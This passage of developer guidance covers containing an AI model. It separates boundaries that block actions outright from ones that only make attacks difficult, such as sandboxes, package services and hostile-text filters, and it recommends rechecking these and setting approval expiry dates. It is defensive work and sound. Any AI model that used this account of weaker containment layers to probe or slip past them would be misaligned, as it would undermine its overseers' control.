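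Developers can't list in advance what a stronger model will discover, but they can note whether each boundary in the release record blocks an action outright or only makes an attack too difficult. A mail server that rejects every outside address blocks the action outright, unless someone can take over the server. The sandbox, the package service and any filter that looks for hostile text all depend on attacks being too difficult. When a new model arrives, developers should recheck these boundaries first, and they may move the sandbox to a separate machine or a stricter form of isolation before switching to the new model.

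The developers should also give the approval an end date, perhaps six months after release. Changes outside the company, such as a new method of attack or a different default at the provider, may not set off any of the triggers. The assistant then stops working on the end date unless its owner reviews the record again and signs it.
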